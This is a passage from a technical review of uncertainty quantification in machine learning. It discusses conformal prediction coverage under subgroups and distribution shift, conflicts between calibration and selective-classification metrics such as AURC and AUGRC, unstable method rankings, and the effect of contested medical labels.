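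Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 1% of all patients, and even if every miss falls in one such subgroup, they miss at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can meet the requirement with intervals whose expected length is essentially shorter than this kind of solution gives. Protecting every conceivable subgroup of this size therefore makes the intervals very wide for everyone.

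These theorems concern guarantees that hold for any distribution. They do not show that a given model has poor coverage for some patients. Methods that assume outcomes vary smoothly with the inputs can still approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows.

### Separate cut-offs for chosen groups

A developer who defines a few groups in advance can get a coverage guarantee for each by calibrating them separately, a technique called Mondrian conformal prediction. The same proof applies within each group, as long as the group's calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable.

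A study by You and colleagues grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded a chosen measurement. Using a separate cut-off for each group, instead of one for all patients, reduced the average gap between target and actual coverage in the worse-covered group. The gap shrank for all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. But when the study examined the intensive-care hospitals one at a time, the gain was smaller for all three models, and for one it became a small loss that was within statistical error. For the other two, much of the apparent gain came from hospitals with too little coverage cancelling out hospitals with too much.

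Calibrating by outcome as well as predicted risk raised the coverage of deaths from 16.1% to 90.8%. However, 63.7% of patients then got a prediction set containing both survival and death, which gives a doctor no information.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a more flexible repair. The developer specifies a family of ways the patient population might be reweighted and gets coverage for all of them. You and colleagues tried this with a family based on predicted risk and the amount of missing data. Across a wide range of patient groups, the largest coverage gap was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for their own method. On the two groups their method was designed for, the 2023 method had a slightly larger gap, at 3.6 points compared with 3.1.

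### Coverage under distribution shift

A change in the mix of patients alone can break the guarantee. In the earlier example, if the poorly covered group grows from 10% to 30% of patients, overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%, even though nothing has changed within either group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this by resampling a test set to change the proportions of its labels. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes three algorithms for this problem. They kept their target coverage in every tested mix of 26 domains, while standard conformal prediction fell short in some. Using the worst-case cut-off also met the target, but gave far more coverage than necessary.

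New cameras and hospitals are harder to correct for, because the scores can change within each group too. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports that one network, using the score described above and a 90% target, had 90.5% coverage on test retinal photographs from its own dataset but 65.7% on photographs from a different dataset. Three other conformal scores also met the target on the first dataset, but their coverage on the second was 66.9%, 71.0% and 76.6%. All four scores had the same guarantee, so it could not be used to predict which would have the highest coverage on the second dataset.

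The loss of coverage varies widely between applications. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* found that coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% when photographs came from another type of device. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, coverage on ImageNet photographs fell from 87% at the mildest level of added noise to 50% at the most severe.

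Coverage can also rise above its target. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated prediction regions for vehicle paths on traffic slower than five metres per second. On faster traffic, coverage was 99.8% against a target of 90%, because fast vehicles tend to follow straighter paths, so the regions were larger than necessary. A developer who calibrated on fast roads and then used the system in slow city traffic would get regions that were too small, which is the more dangerous error.

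One repair is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, which sorts pancreatic tumours into subtypes, coverage on a different group of patients was 84.7% with or without these weights, against a target of 95%. Another repair is to assume a limit on how far the data can shift and raise the cut-off accordingly. On slightly blurred ImageNet photographs, this increased coverage from 87.4% to 96.0%, but the typical set grew from 1.8 labels to 6.8. Under heavier distortion, the shift exceeded the assumed limit and coverage fell again.

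Recalibrating on local data is more dependable. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 labelled images from an external dataset to set a new cut-off, and coverage on another 1,000 images from that dataset was 90.2%. A clinic that does this needs experts to label the images first and must repeat the work when its camera or patients change.

### Set size as an uncertainty measure

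Angelopoulos and Bates treat the size of a prediction set as an indicator of the model's certainty, since sets grow when the model is uncertain or the image is difficult. Used this way, set size is an uncertainty measure like entropy, but the two can rank images differently. Set size also depends on which conformal score the developer chose.

The score used so far looks at each grade's probability separately. The adaptive score that Angelopoulos and Bates describe instead adds up probabilities, starting with the most likely grade, until the total reaches the cut-off. Here are the results for the two images from the earlier comparison of entropy with the top probability, supposing that calibration gives a cut-off of 0.85 for both scores:

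| | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Set from separate probabilities | grades 0 and 1 | grade 0 |
| Set from the adaptive score | grades 0 and 1 | grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 |

The right image is more uncertain by entropy and by the adaptive sets, but less uncertain by the other sets. With the other sets, the software would return only "no disease" for a patient with a 30% chance of having grade 2 or worse. Both kinds of set can have 90% coverage over the whole population.

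Measured differences in set size between scores can be just as large. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to the object classes reported by a detector for driving scenes, with a coverage target of 99%. The adaptive score produced sets of 3.46 classes on average, while a version that penalized large sets averaged 1.76. Both used the same detector and had coverage above 99%.

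Some prediction sets are empty. If a two-class model is right more than 90% of the time, a 90% target can give a cut-off of 0.3, so that only classes with a probability of at least 0.7 enter the set. An image with a probability of 0.5 for each class then gets an empty set, although the prediction is as uncertain as possible. Reading a small set as a sign of certainty would be a mistake here. The blood-cell study avoids it by sending both empty sets and sets with several classes for review.

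A set with one label can also be wrong. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease and tested them on patients from another hospital. Coverage was between 21% and 25% against a target of 90%. One model returned a single label for every patient and had a coverage of 23.7%. It would have had the same coverage if it had called everyone ill, because 23.7% of the patients had the disease. Eniolade's checklist for clinical readiness still counts a high share of single-label sets in a model's favour. The test was unusually harsh, with only 97 patients and seven of the 24 inputs filled in from the training data, so the results are weak evidence about kidney models in general, but they do show that sets can stay small when coverage falls far below its target.

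In other studies, set size was a useful warning sign. When the skin-lesion system moved to the new device, its average set grew from 1.56 labels to 1.89, and the share of single-label sets fell from 51% to 26%. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* tested a lymphoma classifier on shifted data. The classifier misclassified 129 of 789 samples, and the conformal version flagged 112 of those 129 as uncertain. Such flags are less useful if the software also flags many correct answers.

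### A guarantee for sets and the risk of one decision

Those who prefer conformal prediction to a bare uncertainty score stress how little it assumes. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that conformal coverage holds for any model and any number of calibration cases, without assumptions about the form of the distribution. A hospital can also check the coverage by counting how often the prediction sets contain the true answer. By contrast, an entropy of 0.4 does not correspond to any particular error rate, and some scores depend on settings that the developer chose, such as the dropout rate. Developers can still use other uncertainty measures by building them into the conformal score. Ries and colleagues scaled the margins around each detected object by the detector's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which made the boxes fit more tightly.

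The guarantee covers prediction sets, but a clinic acts on individual grades. Suppose a clinic accepts the model's answer whenever the set contains one grade and sends all other photographs to a doctor. Of 1,000 patients, 600 get a single grade and 400 get several. With 90% coverage, 100 of the 1,000 sets may miss the true grade. If all 100 are single-grade sets, 17% of the automatic answers are wrong. A manufacturer who cites 90% coverage in a safety argument has therefore not shown that at most 10% of the automatic answers will be wrong.

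Under distribution shift, the accuracy of single-label answers can vary widely. *The dashboard says "perfect"* tested models that detect attacks on computer networks, again with a 90% coverage target. A model calibrated on 2017 data and used on 2018 data had a coverage of only 15%, but 97.9% of its single-label answers were right. With the years reversed, coverage was higher, at 26%, but only 42.3% of the single-label answers were right. In both directions, the share of sets without exactly one label rose far above its normal level of about 10%, so an operator could have noticed the shift without knowing any true labels. But the operator could not have used coverage to tell which model's single-label answers were still safe to use.

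Coverage also counts every miss equally, whether the set leaves out mild or proliferative disease. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extension called risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the share of misses, so a hospital can give more weight to missing a severe case. The loss is still averaged over patients, so the guarantee does not limit the chance that a particular patient whose set contains only grade 0 has a diseased eye.

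## Why the metrics that grade uncertainty estimates conflict

Coverage is one of many metrics, and two metrics applied to the same estimates can rank two systems in opposite orders. Sometimes both rankings are right, because the metrics measure different things. In other cases the conflict comes from the unit of measurement, from a few test images, or from a doubtful label, and choosing the system with the better score would be a mistake.

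### Calibration and ranking

The most common metric for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the test images into bins by the model's confidence in its answer, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|.$$

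Here $N$ is the number of test images, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that bin.

The Brier score is the average Brier loss over the test set, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average log loss, so lower values are better for both. The AUROC for errors, defined earlier, depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores.

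Suppose two models each sort images into two classes, and each is right on 90% of them. The first gives a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The second gives 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong.

| Metric | Always 0.9 | 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE with one bin | 0 | 0.089 |
| ECE with a bin for each confidence | 0 | 0.107 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| NLL | 0.325 | 0.400 |
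| AUROC for errors | 0.5 | 1 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but a clinic cannot use its confidence to choose images for review. The second is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.989. Yet the clinic would catch all of the second model's errors if a doctor reviewed every image with a confidence below 0.985. It would need labelled images to find that threshold, because a confidence of 0.98, taken at face value, does not suggest that an image needs review.

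The second model is also easier to repair. A developer could learn from labelled images that 0.99 marks right answers and 0.98 marks wrong ones, and replace the two numbers with 1 and 0. This would fix the calibration without changing the order of the images. The first model can't be corrected this way, because it gives every image the same number, which contains no information about which answers are wrong.

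The choice of bins affects the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. The second model is slightly underconfident when it is right and very overconfident when it is wrong, and these errors add up only if they fall in separate bins. With ten equal bins, a common choice, both confidences would fall in the top bin, where the errors partly cancel, and the ECE would be 0.089.

The two models have similar Brier scores but different faults. The Brier score adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. The first model's 0.180 comes entirely from poor separation, and the second model's 0.192 comes entirely from poor calibration. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to grading error detection with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score,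 because they mix these two faults. They add that these rules only work for scores that are probabilities, which excludes many others, such as the density of an image's features.

### Accuracy and the area under the risk-coverage curve

AUROC ignores the number of errors, so it can improve when a model gets worse. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and has an AUROC of 0.80. A second version makes the same errors and 100 new ones, and each new error has a higher uncertainty score than every correct answer. The AUROC rises to about 0.90, although the model is wrong twice as often.

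Jaeger and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever an uncertainty method changes the model's answers, as dropout and methods that alter the training loss do. Each method then has its own set of errors to detect, and some sets are easier to detect than others.

They recommended a metric that takes accuracy into account. Let the model answer only the share $u$ of images on which it is most confident, and let $r(u)$ be its error rate on those images, called the selective risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages this over every possible share:

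$$\mathrm{AURC}=\int_0^1 r(u)\,du.$$

In the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), "coverage" means the share of images the model answers. In the two-model example, the model that always gives 0.9 has an AURC of 0.100 if it chooses which images to answer at random. The other model has an AURC of 0.005.

A published comparison between ConfidNet and dropout reversed when the methods were graded by AURC instead of AUROC. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better AUROC than the top probability averaged over dropout runs, as its developers had reported. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, which tends to improve AURC. Dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 0.0052 against ConfidNet's 0.0053 on CIFAR-10 and 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100.

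### The 2024 correction

Three of the four researchers who made that recommendation later withdrew it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with new collaborators, shows that AURC can improve when a system gets worse in every respect.

Suppose two systems each grade 20 images. System A makes two errors, one on its most confident image and one on its least confident. System B makes three, on the images ranked 9th, 10th and 11th by confidence. B is less accurate and ranks its errors worse, with an AUROC of 0.47 compared with 0.50, but its AURC is better, at 0.12 compared with 0.18 (lower is better). A's selective risk is 100% if it answers only its most confident image, 50% if it answers two and 33% if it answers three. AURC averages selective risk over all 20 possible cutoffs, and these few high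 values dominate A's average.

The cause is the division by the number of images answered. Among 1,000 images, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in 500th place. Traub and colleagues divide by the number of all images instead, which turns $r(u)$ into $u\,r(u)$, the share of all images that the model both answers and gets wrong. They call the new average the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC):

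$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 u\,r(u)\,du=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. The error in first place now counts only twice as much as the one in 500th place. Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC, with the other fixed, always lowers the AUGRC. System A scores 0.053 and system B 0.083, so the better system wins. The model that gained 100 easy errors goes from 0.023 to 0.036, so extra errors no longer improve its score. Twice the AUGRC is also a probability. It is the chance that two randomly drawn images are both errors, or that one is an error on which the model was more confident than on the other.

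On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the predictive entropy of dropout runs with Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier to produce a separate score for declining to answer. Deep Gamblers was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but it had the worse AURC because of a few very confident errors out of 446. The most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. The researchers also compared 13 uncertainty scores across six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. The rankings under each metric were mostly stable when they redrew the test images 500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

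AURC's emphasis on confident errors is defensible in a safety-critical system, because no practical threshold would catch those errors. Selective risk and generalised risk also suit different purposes. Suppose a model receives one image from each of 1,000 patients, answers 200 of them and gets 10 of those wrong. A patient who receives an answer faces a 5% chance of error, which is the selective risk. Across all 1,000 patients, 1% receive an undetected wrong answer, which is the generalised risk. The trouble with AURC comes from averaging selective risk over all thresholds. A clinic with a fixed threshold needs only the risk at that threshold, not the average of either risk.

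Some conclusions hold under both metrics. Jaeger and colleagues found using AURC that no published score consistently beat the plain top probability, with or without dropout, across realistic causes of error. Traub and colleagues found the same for the top probability using AUGRC, although dropout improved it in most settings. Dropout also outperformed ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under both metrics.

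A metric can change even when the predictions stay the same. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a very high one may be rounded to exactly 1. Images that had different probabilities then tie and can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues graded a vision transformer, a common type of image model, on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of its top probability was 0.69 with 16-bit numbers, 0.86 with the standard 32 bits and 0.95 with 64 bits. Rounding affects more accurate models more, because more of their probabilities are close to 1. A comparison that ignores rounding could make a good uncertainty measure look bad.

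### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar images

Researchers who work on out-of-distribution inputs usually evaluate a score by how well it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that this does not measure error detection, which most of these researchers say is their goal. Under this metric, flagging an image from a new camera counts as a success even if a retinal model grades the image correctly, and so does not flagging an image from a familiar camera that the model misgrades.

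Metrics for detecting outliers and metrics for detecting misclassifications can favour different models. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image onto another. CutMix gave a better AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits, but standard training gave a better AURC on CIFAR-100 itself.

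To settle such cases, Li and colleagues combine two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely errors, each with its own threshold. The model answers only if an image passes both, and every unfamiliar image it answers counts as an error. The standard network does better on their combined metrics. But one of these metrics, DS-F1, uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images. A clinic has to choose its thresholds before it sees the images, so it should expect a worse result. The comparison also depends on the mix of images in the test set. More handwritten digits would give more weight to CutMix's advantage, and nobody knows in advance how many unfamiliar images a clinic will receive.

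### Thirteen metrics for numerical predictions

Metrics for numerical predictions vary even more. A model that predicts the pressure in an eye typically outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which together define a bell curve. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of grading such predictions.

| Metric | What it calculates | Does it depend on the outcome's unit? |
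|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Typical error of the predicted means | Yes |
| Sharpness | Typical width of the predicted distributions | Yes |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | Distance between the predicted distribution and the true value | Yes |
| Interval score | Width of an interval, plus a penalty that grows with the distance of each miss | Yes |
| Pinball loss | Errors in the predicted quantiles | Yes |
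| NLL | Average log loss | Yes, by an added constant |
| Calibration score | Squared gap between stated and observed frequencies at several probability levels | No |
| Expectation of coverage probability error (ECPE) | Gap between target and actual coverage at several levels | No |
| Quantile calibration error (QCE) | The same kind of gap at one level, within bins of similar standard deviation | No |
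| Expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) | Relative gap between stated standard deviation and actual error, within bins | No |
| Interval coverage | Gap between target and actual coverage of 95% intervals | No |
| Coverage width-based criterion (CWC) | Interval width as a share of the outcome's range, with a penalty for low coverage | No |
| Uncertainty calibration error (UCE) | Gap between stated variance and squared error, within bins | Yes, squared |

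Three of these need a formula. If $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution, so that $F(z)$ is the predicted chance of a value no higher than $z$, and $y$ is the true value, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts a single value with no spread, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

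For the ENCE, the developer sorts the cases into $B$ bins by predicted standard deviation. With $s_j$ for the typical stated standard deviation in bin $j$ and $e_j$ for the root mean squared error there,

$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{|s_j-e_j|}{s_j}.$$

A bin with a stated standard deviation of 2 and an actual error of 3 contributes 0.5 to this average.

The CWC starts from the average interval width $w$, divided by the range of the outcomes. If the coverage $c$ is below the target of 0.95, it becomes

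$$\mathrm{CWC}=w\left(1+e^{-50(c-0.95)}\right),$$

and otherwise it is just $w$. At 90% coverage the multiplier is already 13.

Wibbeke and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of five small networks on each of 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They then ranked the datasets by each metric's score for the ensemble, from best to worst, and calculated the rank correlations between metrics. On the real datasets, the metrics in the first six rows of the table produced similar rankings. The next four formed a second cluster, though ENCE belonged to it only loosely, and the last three fitted neither cluster. Some correlations between the two clusters were moderately negative. The ensemble for one dataset ranked as highly reliable on the metrics in the first cluster but last on those in the second.

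With noise-free synthetic outcomes, most of the negative correlations disappeared, but the clusters remained. Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that the metrics conflict whatever the data. They attribute the agreement within the first cluster to its metrics being proper scoring rules.

### What the comparison across datasets can show

That explanation does not fit two of the six metrics in the first cluster. RMSE does not use the predicted uncertainty, and sharpness does not use the outcomes, so sharpness is not a scoring rule. However, all six depend on the outcome's unit. Recording pressures in a unit a thousand times smaller would multiply five of them by 1,000 and add 6.9 to the NLL, while the four metrics in the second cluster would stay the same.

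Wibbeke and colleagues describe scaling the inputs to between 0 and 1 but do not mention scaling the outcomes. If they did not scale the outcomes, the first cluster may largely have ranked the datasets by the size of their outcomes. The synthetic data would not remove this effect, because one of its functions, an inverse tangent, never exceeds 1.6, while another, Friedman's second function, can exceed 1,000.

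Scaling the outcomes would not remove the conflict either, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. For a bell-shaped prediction with the correct mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected CRPS is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or about $0.56\sigma$. Two perfectly calibrated models, one for an outcome with a noise level of 1 and one for an outcome with a noise level of 10, would therefore score 0.56 and 5.6, while both would have an ENCE close to 0. Proper scoring rules reward accuracy as well as calibration, so they should rank datasets differently from a metric that measures only calibration. Developers usually have to choose between models for the same data, where the unit is the same for all, rather than between datasets.

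### Before and after recalibration

The study's second experiment is closer to that choice. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the ensembles on the real datasets, including one that rescales all the predicted variances and another that corrects the predicted cumulative probabilities. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved by more than 3% while another got worse by more than 3%. A developer could therefore call the same correction a success or a failure, depending on which metric they reported. The metrics in the first cluster often changed by less than 3%, and Wibbeke and colleagues consider them less sensitive to changes in uncertainty.

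Much of the conflict comes from the 3% threshold. If every stated standard deviation is 10% too small, the expected CRPS rises by only 0.3%, because most of the CRPS comes from noise that no model could predict. The ENCE rises from about 0 to 0.11, a far larger relative change. Both metrics correctly get worse, but only the ENCE crosses the threshold. Percentage changes in NLL have little meaning because its zero point depends on the unit of measurement. A rise from 7.0 to 7.1 is 1.4%, but in a unit a thousand times larger, the same rise would be from about 0.1 to 0.2, or about 100%.

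CRPS is still not very sensitive to standard deviations that are too small. They would have to be about a third too small to raise CRPS by 3%, and by then intervals meant to contain 95% of true values would contain only 82%. That is a serious fault in a safety-critical system, and a developer who watched only the CRPS could easily overlook it.

### The controlled test

To find out which metrics to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions with a known amount of noise and then distorted them in four ways. They multiplied all the standard deviations by 0.9, multiplied the standard deviations by factors ranging from 0.9 to 1.1, multiplied all the predicted means by 0.9, or multiplied both means and standard deviations by varying factors. A metric passed if its score worsened by more than 3%.

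ENCE, CWC and UCE passed most consistently. In the fourth scenario, the other metrics in ENCE's cluster improved for about half the datasets. When only the means were multiplied by 0.9, NLL was the only metric in the first cluster that passed reliably, and the other metrics in that cluster often improved. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE for general use. They call CWC the most stable metric, but note that it covers only one confidence level and depends on the penalty constant, which was 50 here.

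Some of the metrics' supposed failures may have been correct responses. In the simulation, each prediction is the true value plus random noise. If the true value is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 1. Multiplying the prediction by 0.9 lowers it by 0.2 on average but also shrinks the noise to 0.9, so the typical error falls to 0.92. RMSE and CRPS should therefore improve, while a calibration metric should get worse because the stated standard deviation no longer matches the error. Whether the scaling reduces the error depends on how large the outcomes are compared with the noise, which differs between datasets.

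The test also had no cases where the score should have improved or stayed the same, so a metric whose score always got worse would have passed every time. The results therefore show how often each metric signals a problem, but not how often that signal is false.

Both of the recommended metrics have faults that the test could not reveal. The CWC is 0, its best possible value, when every interval has zero width, even though such intervals contain almost none of the true values. It also jumps when coverage falls below the target. In the smallest dataset, which has 164 cases and leaves 49 for testing, there is no penalty if 47 true values fall inside the intervals, but the score is multiplied by 2.75 if only 46 do. ENCE has the same weakness as the ECE. A model could give every patient the same standard deviation, equal to its typical error over the whole test set, and get an ENCE close to 0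 without indicating which predictions to doubt. On the synthetic datasets, ENCE also ranked the ensembles in roughly the opposite order to most other metrics. This may be because it divides by the predicted uncertainty, which can turn a tiny gap into a large ratio when there is no noise.

The study shows that common metrics can disagree about the same correction on the same data, although the 3% threshold and small test sets make the exact frequency uncertain. It does not establish that ENCE and CWC are generally the best metrics. Kristoffersson Lind and others, whom Wibbeke and colleagues cite, preferred the calibration score in an earlier comparison. The weakness of average coverage described earlier also applies here, because the errors from standard deviations that are too small for some cases and too large for others can almost cancel out. Detection was least reliable on the smallest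 datasets, and Wibbeke and colleagues suggest using at least 500 to 1,000 cases to grade calibration.

### Rankings that change with the training data

A small training set creates a different problem, because the result then depends heavily on which cases happen to be in it. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this for numerical predictions. For each of up to five training sizes, from 30 to 500 cases, they drew 50 different training sets from the same pool. They trained six methods on each one and graded them on a fixed test set. From the 50 scores, they estimated the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than a deep ensemble:

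| Dataset | 30 cases | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the synthetic data, ensembles are better with 30 training cases and dropout is better from 50 upwards. On the energy data, dropout is better until somewhere between 100 and 200 cases, after which ensembles are better. On the concrete data, neither method is clearly better, even with 200 cases.

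A probability of 1.00 refers to the average over many training sets, but a developer usually has only one. With 50 synthetic training cases, dropout's average advantage was 0.015, about the same as the variation from one training set to the next. Zhan and colleagues calculate that a single new experiment of that size would rank the two methods correctly only 72% of the time, and that it took 200 cases to reach 80%.

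Results vary between training sets, so a single comparison is unreliable. The order of the average scores also reverses as the data grow. Zhan and colleagues say the mean CRPS does not show the reversal in the synthetic data, but their own means show it. Dropout's mean was higher than that of ensembles with 30 cases (0.240 against 0.223) and lower with 50 (0.192 against 0.206). The reversal is a real change in which method is better, not a flaw in the metric, so a comparison made with 50 patients may not predict which method will be better with 200.

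Some results in the table call for caution. On the robot-arm data, the ensembles' average CRPS rose from 0.47 with 100 training cases to 0.54 with 500, which suggests a training problem rather than a general weakness of ensembles. On the concrete data, conformal intervals with a 90% target had 93% coverage with 30 training cases but only 59% with 500. Coverage should not fall this far if the test cases come from the same source as the training pool, and the same procedure reached 90% on the robot-arm data. The concrete results may therefore include an unnoticed distribution shift. The fixed test sets also leave out a source of variation, because a clinic with few training cases usually has few test cases too.

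### Stable scores and useless intervals

Zhan and colleagues recommend CRPS for small training sets because it varied much less between them than NLL did. NLL has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. A single network often predicted almost no uncertainty. Its CRPS stayed moderate, but its NLL on the synthetic data exceeded a million unless the researchers put a lower limit on the predicted standard deviation.

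This stability has a drawback, which is clearest in the energy data. With 50 training cases, the single network had a better (lower) average CRPS than conformal prediction, 0.22 compared with 0.31. The probability that conformal prediction really has the better average was 0.000. A developer who chose by CRPS would therefore pick the network, even though its 90% intervals contained the true value in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 95% for conformal prediction.

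Part of the gap arose because conformal prediction had to set aside a fifth of its few training cases for calibration, and because Zhan and colleagues had to turn its intervals into bell curves to calculate a CRPS. Still, the network could get the better score only because the CRPS of a prediction with almost no spread is close to its absolute error. CRPS measures the accuracy of predictions and the quality of their uncertainty estimates together, and here the network's good accuracy outweighed the complete failure of its uncertainty estimates.

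Even two proper scoring rules can rank methods differently. Zhan and colleagues ranked the methods by CRPS and by interval score on the synthetic data. The two rankings typically agreed on about 12 of the 15 pairs of methods with 30 training cases, and on about 13 with 500. With 100 cases, the rankings were almost unrelated for a few training sets.

### When doctors disagree about the right answer

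All these metrics assume that the label is correct, but in medicine it often comes from a vote. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for the AUROC for separating diseased from healthy patients. They replaced each image's majority label with the share of annotators who saw the condition. An X-ray that two of three radiologists call abnormal then counts as two-thirds of a diseased case and one-third of a healthy one. In the ordinary metric, it counts as fully diseased, like an X-ray that all three call abnormal.

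Replacing the majority label with the radiologists' votes changed which model was best. On one collection of chest X-rays, EfficientNet had the highest AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung when scored against the majority label, at 0.958, ahead of VGG-16 at 0.928. When scored against the votes, it fell to third place with 0.903, and VGG-16 led with 0.924. In the main comparison of four networks, the leader changed on three of the ten chest X-ray tasks.

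Some changes in ranking are unimportant. Among ten models from a public leaderboard, the best one at detecting an enlarged heart fell to sixth place, but it was only 0.004 behind the new leader. Some tasks also seem to have very few positive images. On another collection, one network scored 0.145 for detecting a collapsed lung, far worse than chance, so a handful of images could probably reorder the models there.

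Lionetti and colleagues also tested whether the new rankings were more stable by redrawing the annotations 1,000 times. The version based on votes was significantly more stable on eight of nine tasks for average precision, a related metric, but on only three for AUROC.

The study graded the models' predictions, not their uncertainty scores, but contested labels affect uncertainty metrics at least as directly. Lionetti and colleagues list the grading of diabetic retinopathy among the tasks on which experts disagree. Suppose that two-thirds of specialists would refer a patient with a certain kind of eye, and a clinic uses a large panel's majority vote as the label, so every such eye is labeled "refer". A model that gives referral a probability of 0.67 matches the specialists' opinions, but its ECE on these images is 0.33 because its answer is always right according to the label. A model that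 gives a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0. If the label came from one randomly chosen specialist instead, the first model's ECE would be about 0 and the second's about 0.33.

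## Experiments comparing uncertainty measures on the same model

To compare uncertainty measures fairly, a researcher can save one set of predictions and apply several formulas to it. The model, its errors and the labels stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the formula. In these experiments, the best measure depends on the task. For one task, choosing which cases to hand over, a proof also shows which measure should perform best.

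### Why total uncertainty should decide which cases to hand over

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman and colleagues consider a model that answers its least uncertain images and hands over the rest. Their metric is the AURC with any chosen loss in place of the error rate. Suppose there are $n$ images, and let $c_j$ be the expected loss on the image in position $j$, counting from the least uncertain. If the model answers $k$ images, its expected loss per answer is the average of $c_1$ to $c_k$. Averaging over every possible $k$ gives

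$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,c_j,\qquad w_j=\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac1k.$$

The image in position $j$ is included in every average from $k=j$ onwards, so the weights fall from the first position to the last. If the image in position $i$ has a higher expected loss than a later image in position $j$, swapping them lowers the weighted sum by $(w_i-w_j)(c_i-c_j)$. Such a swap is always possible unless the images are ordered from lowest expected loss to highest, so this order minimizes the weighted sum.

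With three images, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If the expected losses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, ranking the images from lowest to highest expected loss gives an average of 0.2, and the reverse order gives 0.4. The argument depends only on the weights falling from each image to the next, so it also applies to the AUGRC, whose weights fall in equal steps.

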